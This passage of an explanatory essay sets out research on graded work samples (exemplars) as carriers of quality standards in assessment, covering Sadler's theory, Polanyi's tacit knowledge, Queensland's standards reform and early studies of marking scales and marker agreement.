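# Exemplars as carriers of quality standards: what research on graded work samples shows, and what it means for work delegated to AI agents

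## What an exemplar is, and how it differs from a criterion, a rubric and a model answer

In education, an exemplar is a sample of work that a teacher chooses to illustrate a stated level of quality for students. It might be an essay that barely passed or a laboratory report that earned the top grade. Teachers use exemplars alongside written marking criteria, mostly for work that has no single right answer, such as essays, designs and presentations. The theory behind this practice owes most to Royce Sadler, an Australian scholar of assessment. He has argued since the 1980s that experienced teachers recognise good work more easily than they can describe it. Anyone who delegates a task to an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps and returns finished work) has a similar difficulty, because they also have to convey how good the result must be.

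Suppose a university sets an essay on whether a town should close its centre to cars, and one cell of the marking guide reads "a logical progression of ideas". Here are two invented openings.

When the council narrowed Mill Street in 2019, traffic fell by a fifth but the shops kept their trade. A survey suggests this is because most of their customers arrive on foot or by bus. If the same holds across the town centre, closing it to cars would cost shopkeepers little. Sales figures from three other streets can be used to test that prediction.

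> Most customers on Mill Street arrive on foot or by bus. Cars cause pollution, which harms children's health. Shops on Mill Street did not lose trade when the council narrowed it in 2019. Many European cities have closed their centres to cars. This essay looks at sales figures from three other streets.

A student learns from the cell that order counts, which most students could have guessed. The author of the second opening may well believe that it meets this criterion, since its facts are relevant, its grammar is sound and its last line announces a plan. Comparing the two openings teaches the student something more specific. Each sentence in the first gives a reason for the next, whereas a reader could shuffle the first four sentences of the second and lose nothing. The student can then apply this shuffling test to their own draft, which the cell alone would not have taught them to do.

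The paragraphs are incomplete too, because they don't show whether the first is excellent or merely adequate. A student might also draw the wrong lesson from them, such as that essays should open with a local street. The student can use the words in the cell to identify the feature that matters and the paragraphs to see what it looks like.

### Criterion, standard and rubric

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, defines a criterion as a property or characteristic of a student's work, and a standard as a particular degree or level of quality. Accuracy and logical progression are criteria, while "accurate enough to pass" refers to a standard. In ordinary speech people use the two words interchangeably, but a student can know every criterion on a list such as "accuracy, coherence, originality" without knowing how much of each is enough.

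A rubric is meant to supply the missing part. It is a table of criteria and levels, with a written description in each cell. A small one for the essay on cars might look like this.

| Criterion | Fail | Pass | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression of ideas | Points in no clear order | A mostly logical progression of ideas | A logical progression of ideas |
| Accuracy | Several errors of fact | Few errors, none serious | No errors of fact |

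The marker picks the cell in each row that best fits the essay. In what Sadler calls analytic grading, the marker then combines the rows, often by giving each cell a number and adding the numbers up. In holistic grading, the marker judges the whole piece first and then refers to particular criteria to explain the judgement. Universities have moved steadily towards analytic grading since the mid-1990s, and by 2009 some required it. Teachers therefore usually introduce exemplars into a course that already has a rubric, and the practical question is often what the exemplars add to it.

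Sadler uses the word codification for attempts to put standards into explicit written form, including rubrics. Much of his later work argues that codification cannot do what its users hope, because a word like "logical" or "few" has no fixed meaning outside a context. His early position was milder. In *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, Sadler (1989) held that neither descriptions nor exemplars are sufficient alone, but that together they offer a practical way to make a teacher's standard available to others. He argued that much of what teachers know about quality is tacit: they can use it in judging but cannot fully put it into words.

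### Exemplar and model answer

The most cited definition of an exemplar is also Sadler's, from 1987. *Why lecturers use exemplars and how they use them* (Hawe, Dixon and Hamilton, 2017) quotes him as defining exemplars as examples "typical of designated levels of quality or competence". The designated level can be low, so a failed essay is a good exemplar of a fail, provided the teacher presents it as one. A set of contrasting-quality exemplars includes weaker and stronger work on the same or a similar task.

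A model answer is a single ideal response that the teacher offers as the target. *Exemplars*, guidance for Sheffield Hallam University staff by Kay, Heron and Tipi, likewise defines a model answer as an example of a "perfect" answer, whereas exemplars come in varying standards. Universities have used model answers for longer, according to Hawe and colleagues, who describe the use of past students' essays, posters and recorded talks as comparatively new. For an algebra problem, a model answer may be all a student needs, since a correct solution is correct whoever writes it. For an essay, it shows only one of many possible approaches and may be far above what students can reach, which is why Monash University's *Create an exemplar* advises staff to avoid model answers.

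In classrooms, the line between an exemplar and a model answer blurs. Smyth and Carless (2020), in *Theorizing how teachers manage the use of exemplars*, interviewed and observed twelve teachers of academic English at a university in Hong Kong. Seven of them used just one exemplar in the observed class, which they mostly put down to lack of time. One of the seven, given the pseudonym Anika, treated a textbook sample as a good model for students to work from. Another, Janet, insisted that an exemplar "is a possibility not a model", but she too shared only one text, a 38-page government report. A single good text is easy to take for a model answer, whatever the teacher calls it. Fear that students will copy exemplars is the most common reason teachers give for not sharing them.

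Sadler argued for showing several pieces at each level because the more criteria there are, the more ways a piece can reach a given quality. To simplify, if an essay earned a bare pass by being strong on exactly two criteria, no matter which, there would be three kinds of bare pass with three criteria and ten with five. A student who has seen only one of the ten cannot yet tell which of its features made it a pass. Students need to see different-looking pieces that earned the same grade before they can tell quality from surface features.

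### Who makes exemplars, and what teachers do with them

Most definitions describe exemplars as work by earlier students. Carless and Chan, in *Managing dialogic use of exemplars*, define them as carefully chosen samples of student work but grant that teachers can write them too. Practice was wider in the twelve Hong Kong classes, where three teachers used student work, three used samples written by a teacher, and six used published texts, such as journal articles and drug safety updates, to show students the choices that experienced writers make. The University of Sussex now also suggests to its staff that an AI tool such as ChatGPT can generate exemplars or at least a starting point.

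Each source of exemplars has a drawback. Student work is authentic and sets a target that other students can plausibly reach, but the teacher must get the author's consent and remove identifying details. A teacher who writes the sample can make a chosen feature easy to see, but writing it takes a good deal of time. A published article is free and written by an expert, though it may not match the task the students have been set.

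The simplest way to use exemplars is to post them online. Grainger, Heck and Carey did this in six teacher-training courses at a regional Australian university, using past essays of 2,000 to 5,000 words (*Are Assessment Exemplars Perceived to Support Self-Regulated Learning in Teacher Education?*, 2018). One course had an essay at every grade from fail to high distinction; others had a single essay. Some were annotated exemplars, meaning that they carried notes. These notes linked passages of the essay to the criteria and standards in the rubric. A tutor went through the grades with students in the master's courses, but nobody discussed the essays in the other courses.

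Other teachers have students do the marking. In an exercise at the University of Warwick, students sit in groups of four with three anonymous essays from the previous year's class, labelled X, Y and Z. The organisers put the essays in the same font and remove the bibliographies, so that students get no clues from how they look. Each student reads and marks all three without marking criteria.

The class Carless and Chan studied gave most weight to discussion. Nine trainee science teachers read two excellent reflective essays at home and noted their strengths and weaknesses. In class, the teacher spent ten minutes explaining the purpose of the exercise. The students then compared notes in pairs for fifty minutes and presented their views for forty, while the teacher mostly asked questions and withheld his own judgement. The essays were the same type as the students' upcoming assignment but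 on a different subject, a common precaution against copying. All these activities are called "using exemplars", but downloading a file is a very different experience from discussing it for an hour and a half.

### Sadler's three conditions

In the 1989 article, Sadler tries to explain why students often do not improve even when teachers regularly give them accurate judgements of their work. Sadler's explanation is that a teacher's judgement is of little use to students who cannot make a similar judgement themselves. To improve, a student must have roughly the same concept of the standard as the teacher, be able to compare the current state of the work with that standard, and have some means of closing the gap. Sadler insists that these are not stages and that all three must be in place at once, while the student is writing, because that is when the student can still change the work.

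The second opening about Mill Street shows how a student can fall short on any of them. The student may not know what a logical progression is. Or they may know, and would spot the fault in somebody else's essay, but not notice that their own leaves out the connections, because they already have them in mind. Or they may see that the paragraph is a set of unconnected facts but not know that they should cut the sentence on pollution and put the survey after the finding it explains.

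Sadler calls it self-monitoring when students generate the information about the gap themselves, and feedback when it comes from someone else. He thinks much teaching aims, or should aim, to move students from feedback to self-monitoring. A grade alone does little for either because it is too condensed for students to act on.

Exemplars help most directly with knowing the standard. Sadler observes that essay writers are at a disadvantage here because they work in private, whereas students of painting or drama routinely see one another's efforts and the teacher's reactions. Marking other people's work also gives students practice in comparison, and they are less defensive about a stranger's essay than about their own. It may even help with the last condition, since other people's work contains solutions that a student had not thought of. But a student can meet one condition without meeting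 the others. Many art critics cannot paint, and a student may recognise the theme of a novel once somebody has pointed it out but be unable to find the theme of an unfamiliar one. In Sadler's account, the ability to judge the quality of one's own work and that of others, which educators call evaluative judgement, is necessary for improvement but not sufficient. Evidence that students mark more accurately after seeing exemplars is therefore not evidence that they write better.

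### How to read the studies

Suppose a teacher posts exemplars online and finds that the students who opened them earned higher marks. The exemplars may have helped, but it is just as possible that keen students open everything and would have done well anyway. Random assignment removes this doubt because chance decides who sees the exemplars, so the groups differ beforehand only by luck. The students who do not see them form the control group. The study tests whether exemplars work better than whatever the control group receives instead, which may be a rubric or no help.

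Many studies compare existing classes. Carless and Chan describe one by Hendry, Armstrong and Bromberger in a first-year law course. Students whose teacher led a discussion of the exemplars did significantly better on the assignment than students whose teacher covered only the weaknesses or did not follow up at all. The result fits the theory, but each group had a different teacher, so a better teacher could have produced the same difference. In a review of 40 studies of exemplars, To, Panadero and Carless found that researchers often assessed students only after the teaching. Teachers also tended to combine exemplars with rubrics or with peer and self-assessment, which makes it hard to tell which of these helped. The reviewers call for experiments that vary one thing at a time.

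In some experiments, students write a first draft, receive the exemplar or the rubric, and revise. The first draft gives the researcher a starting point for each student, but second drafts tend to improve anyway because the writer has had more time. If essays in the exemplar group rise from 60 to 66 and those in a control group that also revises rise from 60 to 64, the exemplars account for two of the six marks. A better second draft also does not show whether the student could do as well on a new task.

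Researchers mark on different scales, so they often convert differences into an effect size, written d. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual marks spread around their average. If the exemplar group averages 66 and the control group 62, and the standard deviation is 10, then

d = (66 − 62) / 10 = 0.4.

With a standard deviation of 5, the same four-mark difference would give a d of 0.8, because it would be large relative to the usual spread of marks. If marks follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that the average student in the exemplar group did better than about 66% of the control group.

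The number of students matters as much as d. With 25 students in each group, a measured d of 0.4 is compatible with a true effect from about −0.16 to 0.96 (the 95% confidence interval), so the exemplars might have done slight harm, nothing, or a great deal of good. With 200 in each group, the range narrows to about 0.2 to 0.6.

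## The argument that written criteria cannot fix a standard of quality

Sadler thinks no teacher can write down everything that separates a pass from a fail in complex work. If one could, exemplars would only repeat the rubric at greater length, and an experiment comparing the two would find little difference. Sadler drew on the philosopher Michael Polanyi for part of the argument and worked on the rest for about thirty years, during which he changed his mind about what teachers should use instead of written criteria.

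### Polanyi on tacit knowledge

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, starts from the fact that people know things they cannot tell. Cyclists keep their balance without being able to say how, and may believe an entirely wrong theory of it. Most people can pick out a friend at a glance, yet any description of that friend would fit millions of strangers. The British police of the time had witnesses build a suspect's likeness from 550 slides of facial features, and even then used the finished picture only as one clue among others.

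To explain this, Polanyi distinguishes focal awareness, which is of what we attend to, from subsidiary awareness, which is of what we rely on. A batter attends to the ball while relying on the bat, and loses the stroke by looking at the bat instead. When people recognise a face, they attend to the person and rely on the features, which is why they cannot list the features afterwards. An experienced marker may read an essay in much the same way, attending to how good it is while relying on details such as the placing of the evidence and the link between one paragraph and the next. The marker would therefore have to reconstruct the criteria if asked for them.

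The experiments that Polanyi cites support a narrower claim. In one, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to expect a shock at the right syllables, but when asked which ones these were, they named the wrong ones. People can therefore learn to tell things apart without knowing how they do it, at least with syllables. Extending this finding to judging essays relies on analogy.

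Polanyi thought that tacit knowledge could be partly made explicit. Researchers who study movement can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, and a trainer can use their findings. But he argues that such lists are always incomplete and that learners still have to discover for themselves how to coordinate the parts. Medical students likewise cannot use a textbook's description of symptoms until they have practised at the bedside. On this account, written criteria can help someone who is also getting practice, so it would be a mistake to cite Polanyi for the view that they are useless.

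### Queensland's attempt to write standards down

Sadler met this problem in practice. In the early 1970s, Queensland, Australia, abolished its external school examinations and had teachers grade their own students, subject to fixed statewide proportions of each grade. A later reform, known as ROSBA, replaced this ranking with grades based on criteria and standards. According to *スタンダード準拠評価論の成立と新たな展開* (石田 [Ishida], 2021), a Japanese study of how Sadler's theory developed, the government began the change in 1980, over strong opposition from the teachers' union and before anyone had worked out how the new system would operate. It then funded an assessment unit to supply the missing theory, and Sadler became the unit's director.

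The unit had to find a way for teachers in different schools to give the same grade to work of the same quality when their students had not sat the same examination. Sadler's 1987 paper, which grew out of this work, names four ways to convey a standard: numerical cut-offs, tacit knowledge, exemplars and verbal descriptions. His 1985 doctoral thesis contains a similar list.

Numerical cut-offs are the easiest criteria to write down. In one of the Board of Secondary School Studies' *Review of school-based assessment (ROSBA) Discussion papers*, Sadler points out that a mark of 73% means little by itself, since the test may have been easy or the teacher generous. In another paper in the series, he criticises a scheme that defined "Sound Achievement" as 50–74%, because a parent or employer learns nothing from that range about what the student can do.

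Teachers can also rely on tacit knowledge. They meet, compare students' work and gradually come to agree, as Queensland's teachers had been doing for years. But students and parents have no access to a standard that exists only in teachers' heads, and teachers' memory of it shifts. Sadler notes that inexperienced markers in particular may start a pile of essays with high expectations and unknowingly lower them when few of the essays are good.

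Verbal descriptions depend heavily on their wording, and Sadler collected examples of bad ones. One set distinguished five grades by whether there was "much evidence", "evidence", "some evidence", "little evidence" or "no evidence" of independent research, which ranks the grades without defining how much evidence each requires. He compares such terms to the word "expensive". A speaker who calls a house expensive may mean that it costs more than similar houses or that it is more than the speaker can afford. A listener can ask which, but the reader of a grade description cannot. He contrasts these terms with a description of a student who can research a topic in the library unaided, interview several people and write an opinion piece good enough for a provincial daily newspaper. He thinks this standard is fairly clear because the public knows the context. Arguably, the description works by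 pointing readers to samples, since anyone who reads newspapers has seen plenty of opinion pieces.

Such descriptions are hard to write. Marilyn McMeniman, a colleague in the unit, included a draft table of standards for music in the same series. The six levels in its row on composing differ largely in whether the student has absorbed almost no musical styles, few, some, many, a large number or "a maximum number". McMeniman added that teachers would need carefully chosen exemplars of student work to support the descriptions. Sadler had come to the same conclusion and favoured combining the two, but he was never confident about the descriptions. Ishida found that in 1982, before taking the job, Sadler had predicted that the reform would probably fail because words could not define the standards it needed.

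### Fuzzy criteria, and criteria that emerge during judging

Sadler explained the reasons more fully in his 1989 article. Some criteria are sharp, such as whether a sum is correct, which a marker can in principle always determine. Others are fuzzy, such as originality, because an essay can fall anywhere between wholly unoriginal and wholly original, with no natural break. Coherence is also fuzzy. It applies to paintings, essays and scenes in a play, but what has to fit together is different in each, and a student who understands coherence in one may not see what it requires in another.

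A rubric also omits most of the criteria that might matter. Sadler gathered about fifty criteria for judging writing from published sources, including flair, tone, transition and support for assertions, but a published list usually has seven to ten. He calls criteria "manifest" when a marker is consciously using them and "latent" otherwise. A latent criterion becomes manifest when a piece of work departs from what the marker takes for granted. Suppose an essay on closing the town centre to cars does well on progression of ideas and accuracy, the two rows of the small rubric shown earlier, but sneers at disabled drivers throughout. Tone is not on the rubric because few essays give a marker reason to think about it. The marker must either ignore a serious fault or use an unannounced criterion.

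In 1989 Sadler regarded the second course as normal and thought students should learn to expect it. Twenty years later, when many universities treated rubrics as binding, he described it as a breach of the implicit agreement that markers would use only the stated criteria. Listing all fifty criteria would not avoid the dilemma, because nobody could apply them all at once. Many also overlap, so changing the vocabulary of a piece may also change its tone.

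A marker with a complete list of criteria would still need to know how to use it. Experienced judges know when to set a criterion aside, and Sadler calls the rules for doing so metacriteria. An essay that opens with its conclusion and works backwards breaks the usual advice on logical order, and may be better as a result. A judge has to know the genre well to tell that essay from a disorganised one.

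When a marker judges a piece one criterion at a time, small shortfalls can also go unnoticed even if they add up to a large one. Suppose a marker overlooks any shortfall of up to four points on a single criterion, and an essay falls four points short on each of six. The marker finds nothing wrong on any criterion, yet the essay is 24 points short overall. (The numbers are invented, but Sadler adapted the reasoning from the psychologist Amos Tversky.) In the 2009 article, Sadler distinguishes quality, which belongs to a work as a whole, from a quality, which is one of its properties.

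Exemplars do not remove all of these difficulties. To explain coherence, a teacher would ideally show several essays that differ only in coherence. Sadler doubts that anyone could collect such a set, because in real writing the properties are mixed together. The two openings about Mill Street come close only because they are a few sentences long and were written for the purpose. Sadler concludes that students have to learn the meaning of fuzzy criteria by judging many pieces of work alongside someone who already judges well. He quotes Polanyi's remark that connoisseurship passes from one person to another "only by example, not by precept".

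### How many exemplars a standard needs

A teacher who uses exemplars to convey part of the standard needs to know roughly how many to show. Sadler's point that more criteria allow more kinds of pass gives a rough answer. The earlier count of bare passes treated each criterion as either strong or weak. With finer scores, the number of kinds grows faster as criteria are added. In an invented example (not Sadler's), a marker scores each criterion from 0 to 3, and the standard is a total of exactly two thirds of the maximum.

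With two criteria the maximum is 6 and the standard is 4, which an essay can reach with three profiles: 3-1, 2-2 and 1-3. With three criteria the standard is 6 out of 9, and there are ten profiles: 2-2-2, six orderings of 3-2-1, and three orderings of 3-3-0. With four criteria the standard is 8 out of 12, so an essay at the standard loses four points. There are 35 ways to spread four lost points over four criteria, but four of them take all four points from one criterion, which has only three to lose. That leaves 31 profiles.

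The count assumes that strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on any other. In the Board of Secondary School Studies papers, Sadler calls this a compensation policy and contrasts it with a policy of minimum requirements. A teacher who adds a minimum requirement considerably reduces the number of profiles.

| Criteria | Total needed | Profiles with free compensation | Profiles if no criterion may score below 1 | Profiles if no criterion may score below 2 |
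|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 of 9 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 of 12 | 31 | 19 | 1 |

One written sentence about minimum scores removes 12 of the 31 profiles in the last row. This is a simple example of why Sadler combined written descriptions with exemplars in the 1980s. Descriptions reduce the number of exemplars a teacher needs, and exemplars give the descriptions something to refer to.

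The number of exemplars needed also depends on where the standard lies. Sadler illustrates this with two dice, which can give 12 in only one way but 7 in six ways. Students' grades behave similarly, with the most combinations in the middle of the range. With three criteria scored as above, there is one way to get the top total of 9 but twelve ways to get 5. A teacher therefore needs more exemplars to show ordinary competent work than to show near-perfect work, although many teachers share only excellent pieces.

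These counts indicate how the difficulty grows, but nobody needs to see all 31 profiles. A student who has seen five quite different passes can imagine a sixth. In real classes, an essay's scores on different criteria also tend to be similar, so a profile such as 3-3-0 is rare. On the other hand, two essays with identical scores can be very different, and the counts don't include that variation.

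### Elastic words and the eye-protector standard

By 2014 Sadler had concluded that writing standards down could not fix them at all. His argument covered classroom rubrics and also the work of agencies in many countries, which were writing down what every graduate should be able to do in the hope that a degree would mean the same thing everywhere.

Sadler describes the words that rubrics use for amounts, such as "strong", "moderate", "limited" and "adequate", as elastic. Rubrics don't define where "limited" ends and "moderate" begins, so markers decide by reference to whatever work they have in front of them. Many handbooks advise markers to read a sample of the essays first to get a feel for the general level. The same rubric can serve for first-year, final-year and graduate students because markers reinterpret "strong" for each group. This elasticity is useful in conversation, but it defeats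 the purpose of a standard, which Sadler defines as a fixed point of reference.

He argues that adding detail does not help. A teacher might expand "integration" into a sentence about how well the parts of a work link into a whole. The reader then has to interpret "well", "link" and "whole", which are as vague as "integration".

Sadler contrasts rubrics with the Australian and New Zealand standard for industrial eye protectors, a 109-page document. To test for medium impact resistance, a technician fires a steel ball, nominally 6 mm across, at specified points on each lens and on the frame, at a speed of 45 to 46.5 metres per second. The lens fails if it cracks right through into two or more pieces, if more than 5 mg of material comes off the surface away from the impact, if the ball goes through, or if anything touches the eye of the dummy head. Strength on one criterion cannot compensate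 for failure on another. Because the standard gives the ball's size in millimetres instead of calling it large or small, any competent technician in any country will understand it in the same way. Sadler thinks a rubric is a different kind of document, and that no amount of careful drafting would turn it into a standard like this one.

The eye-protector standard is sharp partly because the people who wrote it made the difficult judgements beforehand. They agreed to use resistance to a steel ball as the measure of safety, and they left employers to decide whether medium resistance is enough for a given workplace. An examiner could similarly set a maximum number of spelling mistakes for essays. That standard would be precise, but it would cover only a minor matter, and nobody has found a comparable test for the quality of an argument.

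### Why Sadler gave up on rubric plus exemplars, and what he proposed instead

In the 1980s Sadler recommended pairing written criteria with exemplars, but in 2014 he rejected that approach. He argued that a cell in a rubric describes a whole class of work, so it never quite describes any particular exemplar. A marker with a new essay must interpret the general description and then interpret the exemplar as a case of it. The feature that earned the exemplar its grade may not appear in the description at all. Sadler also worried that a fixed set of words with approved samples attached would push work towards uniformity, because assessors would come to look only for what the words mention.

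He still wanted assessors to have an external reference. He argues that people are poor at remembering an absolute level but good at deciding which of two things is better. Comparative judgement, which scores work through many such paired decisions, relies on the same principle. An assessor who has a real piece of work of known standard can compare a new piece with it.

Sadler proposes starting with the work itself. Assessors find a piece that they agree is a pass, clearly above a fail and clearly below the next grade. They then write down why it earned that grade, using whichever criteria matter for that piece. He calls the work, the grade and the justification together a triplet. An invented triplet for the essay on cars could consist of the whole essay that begins with the second opening about Mill Street, the grade "pass", and the following note.

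> The facts are relevant and correct, including the sales figures the writer found. But most paragraphs list points that could come in any order. The customer survey would explain why the shops kept their trade, but the writer never connects the two. The evidence only just makes up for this.

The phrase "good enough" would be very vague in a rubric, but here a reader can look at the evidence and see what was good enough. Sadler makes the same point about words like "flair" and "flow", which assessors usually avoid because nobody can define them. When such a word refers to a particular essay, a reader can see from the essay what it means. Ishida identifies this one-to-one link between words and work as the real change from the 1980s. Both versions combine language with samples, but the later one starts with the sample and uses words to explain it.

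One triplet cannot convey a standard, so Sadler wants several for each grade. He compares them to satellites in a positioning system, each giving a different bearing on the same point. To keep the collection manageable, he would concentrate on the border between pass and fail, then on the level needed for the top grade, and let assessors work out the grades between. Assessors also need to know the task and the conditions in which the student did the work. They would consult the collection only occasionally, to check that their judgement had not drifted. There is a precedent in biology, where biologists failed to find strict definitions for classifying organisms and so use selected specimens with detailed descriptions.

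The plan lacks examples at the border between pass and fail, which Sadler thinks is the most important place to have them. A clear pass shows what lies inside the grade, but to find the border, assessors also need pieces that just pass and pieces that just fail. If passing takes about half marks, the border is also where the number of possible profiles is highest, so a handful of triplets will cover a smaller share of them there than at the top.

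### Vague words may be good enough

Teachers use vague words constantly and mostly understand one another. The grade descriptions for a British school examination in Information Studies in 2000 distinguished "reasonable accuracy", "considerable accuracy" and "complete accuracy". *Is the glass half full or half empty?*, a paper on what examiners think as they judge, raises two possibilities, that such phrases are vague or that they have a meaning examiners and teachers of the subject share. The British researcher Sue Bloxham quotes a history lecturer who no longer needed to look at the written descriptions of each class of degree because they had become "rooted in my mind".

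This objection weakens the broader versions of Sadler's claim. His definition of a standard is strict because he wants grades that are comparable across universities and decades. A student revising a draft needs much less precision. The words "a logical progression of ideas" may prompt the student to reread the essay and move a paragraph, even if neither student nor teacher could say exactly how logical an essay must be to pass. Sadler himself accepts that written standards help teachers plan courses and that people who write them together often reach a shared understanding. Ishida adds that people who only receive the finished rubric do not gain this understanding.

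That observation also limits the objection, because the history lecturer understood the words after years of marking essays, and a new student has no such experience. Vague words therefore work best for people who already know the standard. Studies can test how well they work for everyone else by measuring how closely markers agree and whether students write better with a rubric.

### A few samples also fit many standards

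Sadler's argument against words also applies to exemplars. Suppose a student sees three essays scored for reasoning, evidence and style. Essays with scores of 3-2-1 and 2-2-2 passed, and one with 1-1-1 failed. The rule might be that a pass needs six points in total, or that it needs at least 2 for reasoning. Both rules fit all three essays, but they give different results for a new one with 1-3-3, which has seven points and weak reasoning. If the teacher reveals that this essay passed, the student can discard the second rule, but others still fit, such as a rule that one score of 2 or more is enough. However many essays the teacher adds, some rival rule will always fit them. A real student has a harder task, because essays do not come with scores and the student must first guess which features count.

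Polanyi writes that when people define a word by pointing at examples, they leave a gap that the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort. A learner who succeeds has discovered something that the teacher could not tell. So the value of an exemplar depends partly on the person looking at it, and two students may draw different lessons from the same essay.

Sadler accepts that one example cannot fix a standard, and his main defence is the written reason in each triplet. If the reason given for the 3-2-1 essay is that strong reasoning made up for poor style, the student knows that compensation is possible, but not how much worse the style could have been before the essay failed. Sadler's satellite analogy overstates what triplets can do. A few satellites can locate a receiver because the geometry is known exactly, and essays have no known equivalent. Ishida likewise thinks that Sadler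 relies too much on triplets to bring assessors' judgements into line and gives too little argument for it. Ishida expects triplets to work best in specialised fields where the assessors are already good judges.

Exemplars also leave part of a standard open, so the case for them cannot be that they fix it where words fail. Someone given the phrase "mostly logical" knows to look at the logic but has to guess how good it must be. A graded essay shows the level, but the reader has to guess which features earned the grade. This is a reason to expect an annotated sample to convey more than either the words or the sample alone, though how much more remains unclear.

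### Standards as a community's practice

Other researchers doubt that any document can fix a standard, even one that includes samples. In *'You can see the quality in front of your eyes'* (2012), Bloxham describes this position as interpretive and contrasts it with what she calls the techno-rational view, in which standards are fixed and anyone can read them off a written statement. On the interpretive view, lecturers learn standards by taking part in a community, where they mark alongside colleagues, argue about borderline cases and hear what external examiners think. Each lecturer develops a personal framework from this experience and keeps revising it. Bloxham cites the researcher Suellen Shay, who sees differences between markers as an inevitable result of their different perspectives rather than as errors.

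Bloxham also reports Moss and Schutz's argument that committee members may agree on the words of a standard but cannot control how others read them once they are published. Committees in a hurry also tend to settle on general wording that hides their disagreements. O'Donovan, Price and Rust conclude, and Bloxham agrees, that people come to understand criteria by using them within a community. Students would then need to take part in judging and discussing work, and just posting a collection of triplets online would leave out the most important part.

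Sadler agrees with much of this. In 1989 he described teachers' ability to judge as guild knowledge, and by 2009 he listed shared discussion and tacit knowledge, along with exemplars and explanations, as things assessors need to hold a standard in common. He differs from the interpretive view on stability. He argues that a group that only talks can agree perfectly while its standard slips from year to year, and that its members will not notice unless they have old work to compare with the new. The interpretive view treats such change as a normal part of academic life.

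Bloxham does not fully adopt the interpretive view, because a student cannot tell from agreement within a department whether another university would have given the same grade, and universities cannot simply ask the public to trust them. She gives written criteria a smaller role, as a focus for discussion and a check on lecturers' overall judgements, and suggests that lecturers develop them from real student work. She wants universities to organise these discussions systematically, especially for new staff, but concedes that there is little evidence so far on how well they work.

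## Studies of examiners: do written criteria or graded samples make markers agree?

If graded samples help define a standard that words leave partly open, markers who have samples should agree more closely than markers who have only descriptions. American researchers began to test this in the 1910s, after several of them noticed that teachers gave the same paper widely different marks.

### Ladders of graded samples

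The psychologist Edward Thorndike published a scale for children's handwriting in 1910. He had judges sort samples into groups that seemed to them to rise by equal steps of merit. The Russell Sage Foundation's *A Scale for Measuring the Quality of Handwriting of School Children* presents a rival scale, a sheet of paper with samples at eight points from 20 to 90. A teacher slid a child's page along the sheet until the writing matched a sample, then read off the number. To place the samples, the foundation's staff timed ten people reading 1,578 pages of mostly jumbled words, assuming that the best handwriting is the easiest to read.

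Milo Hillegas, a colleague of Thorndike's, based his 1912 scale of English composition on expert preferences because essay quality can't be measured directly, as speed can. The scale had ten samples with values from 0 to 937. Thorndike explained the arithmetic in *Notes on the Significance and Use of the Hillegas Scale*, using votes from 160 members of a conference of English teachers. He defined one unit as the difference between two samples that 75 out of 100 judges rank correctly, and used a bell curve to convert other majorities into units. Seventy percent of the teachers preferred a paragraph by a college freshman to one by Thackeray, which put the freshman 0.78 units ahead. Thorndike added up such differences to place the samples on a single scale, where two paragraphs by high-school pupils ranked level with Thackeray's.

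The unit is a difference that a quarter of judges get wrong, so Thorndike expected large errors from anyone who used such a scale. He estimated that careful judges would mark an essay more than one unit too low about a quarter of the time, and more than one unit too high another quarter. He still expected the scale to be more accurate than unaided marking. Teachers who mark alone can have a mistaken idea of the levels and can also misjudge an essay against that idea. A shared scale removes the first kind of error.

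Schools in Newton, Massachusetts, soon tried the Hillegas scale. Thomas (1913), in *The Hillegas Scale*, reports that William Learned, a research fellow at Harvard, had fifteen teachers mark fifty pupils' papers out of 100, and mark the same papers three weeks later with the scale. The average gap between the highest and lowest mark for a paper fell from 58 points to 44. The teachers' averages over all fifty papers ranged from 23 to 74 without the scale and from 38 to 61 with it. The scale therefore seems to have reduced differences in how harshly teachers marked overall more than it reduced disagreements about particular papers.

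The high-school teachers had another explanation. In the first round, one of them had marked by the standard of published literature and another by what she could expect from a pupil of that age. They talked this over before the second round, so they might have agreed better even without the scale. Learned had no group that marked twice without one. Thomas, who edited the local English teachers' leaflet, tried the scale and found that few papers resembled any of the samples, so he put the others somewhere towards the middle. If all markers do this, their marks will be closer together but no more accurate.

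Teachers also complained that most of the samples were about books and none contained any conversation. In response, Ballou (1914), in *Scales for the Measurement of English Compositions*, described separate ladders for description, exposition, argument and narration. Fourteen eighth-grade teachers and ten school principals graded 25 real eighth-grade compositions of each type. Their combined judgement determined the six samples on each ladder, which ran from 95% down to 45%. Ballou attached a note of merits and defects to every sample, because two people may give a composition 80% for different qualities. His scale therefore combined a sample, a grade and a written reason, as Sadler's triplet did a century later.

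### Anchor papers and marker training

Examining bodies now often use graded samples, called anchor papers or benchmarks, to prepare markers or to support them while they work. *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* describes the procedure in Britain, where examiners meet to discuss scripts and the mark scheme, then submit some of their marked scripts to a senior examiner, who reviews the marks and gives each of them feedback. This procedure combines samples, written criteria, discussion and correction, so if the examiners agree afterwards, researchers cannot tell from that agreement alone which element produced it.

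Markers disagree a great deal when they have no criteria. Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh (2023), in *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?*, describe a 1961 study in which Paul Diederich and colleagues had 53 people from different professions grade 300 texts without criteria. Every text received at least five different grades. The average correlation between raters was 0.22 for business executives and 0.41 for English teachers, where 1 would mean they ranked the texts identically. The raters fell into five types, depending on whether they cared most about ideas, form, style, mechanics or wording.

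Markers can still disagree widely after training in written criteria. In *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English*, Brimi had 90 high-school teachers from one American school district grade the same student paper after training in a scheme of writing traits. Among the 73 who used a 100-point scale, the marks ran from 50 to 96. Brimi had told the teachers to build a rubric by assigning points to each trait, so some of this spread may come from teachers who agreed about the traits but weighted them differently.

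*Comparative approaches to the assessment of writing* (Bouwer, Lesterhuis and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that marking is worse when the anchor papers do not clearly separate weak, average and strong work.

### What university markers do with written criteria

Written criteria can align markers only if markers use them while judging. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked twelve lecturers from two universities to think aloud as they graded two written assignments. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them to refine, check or justify a grade they already had in mind.

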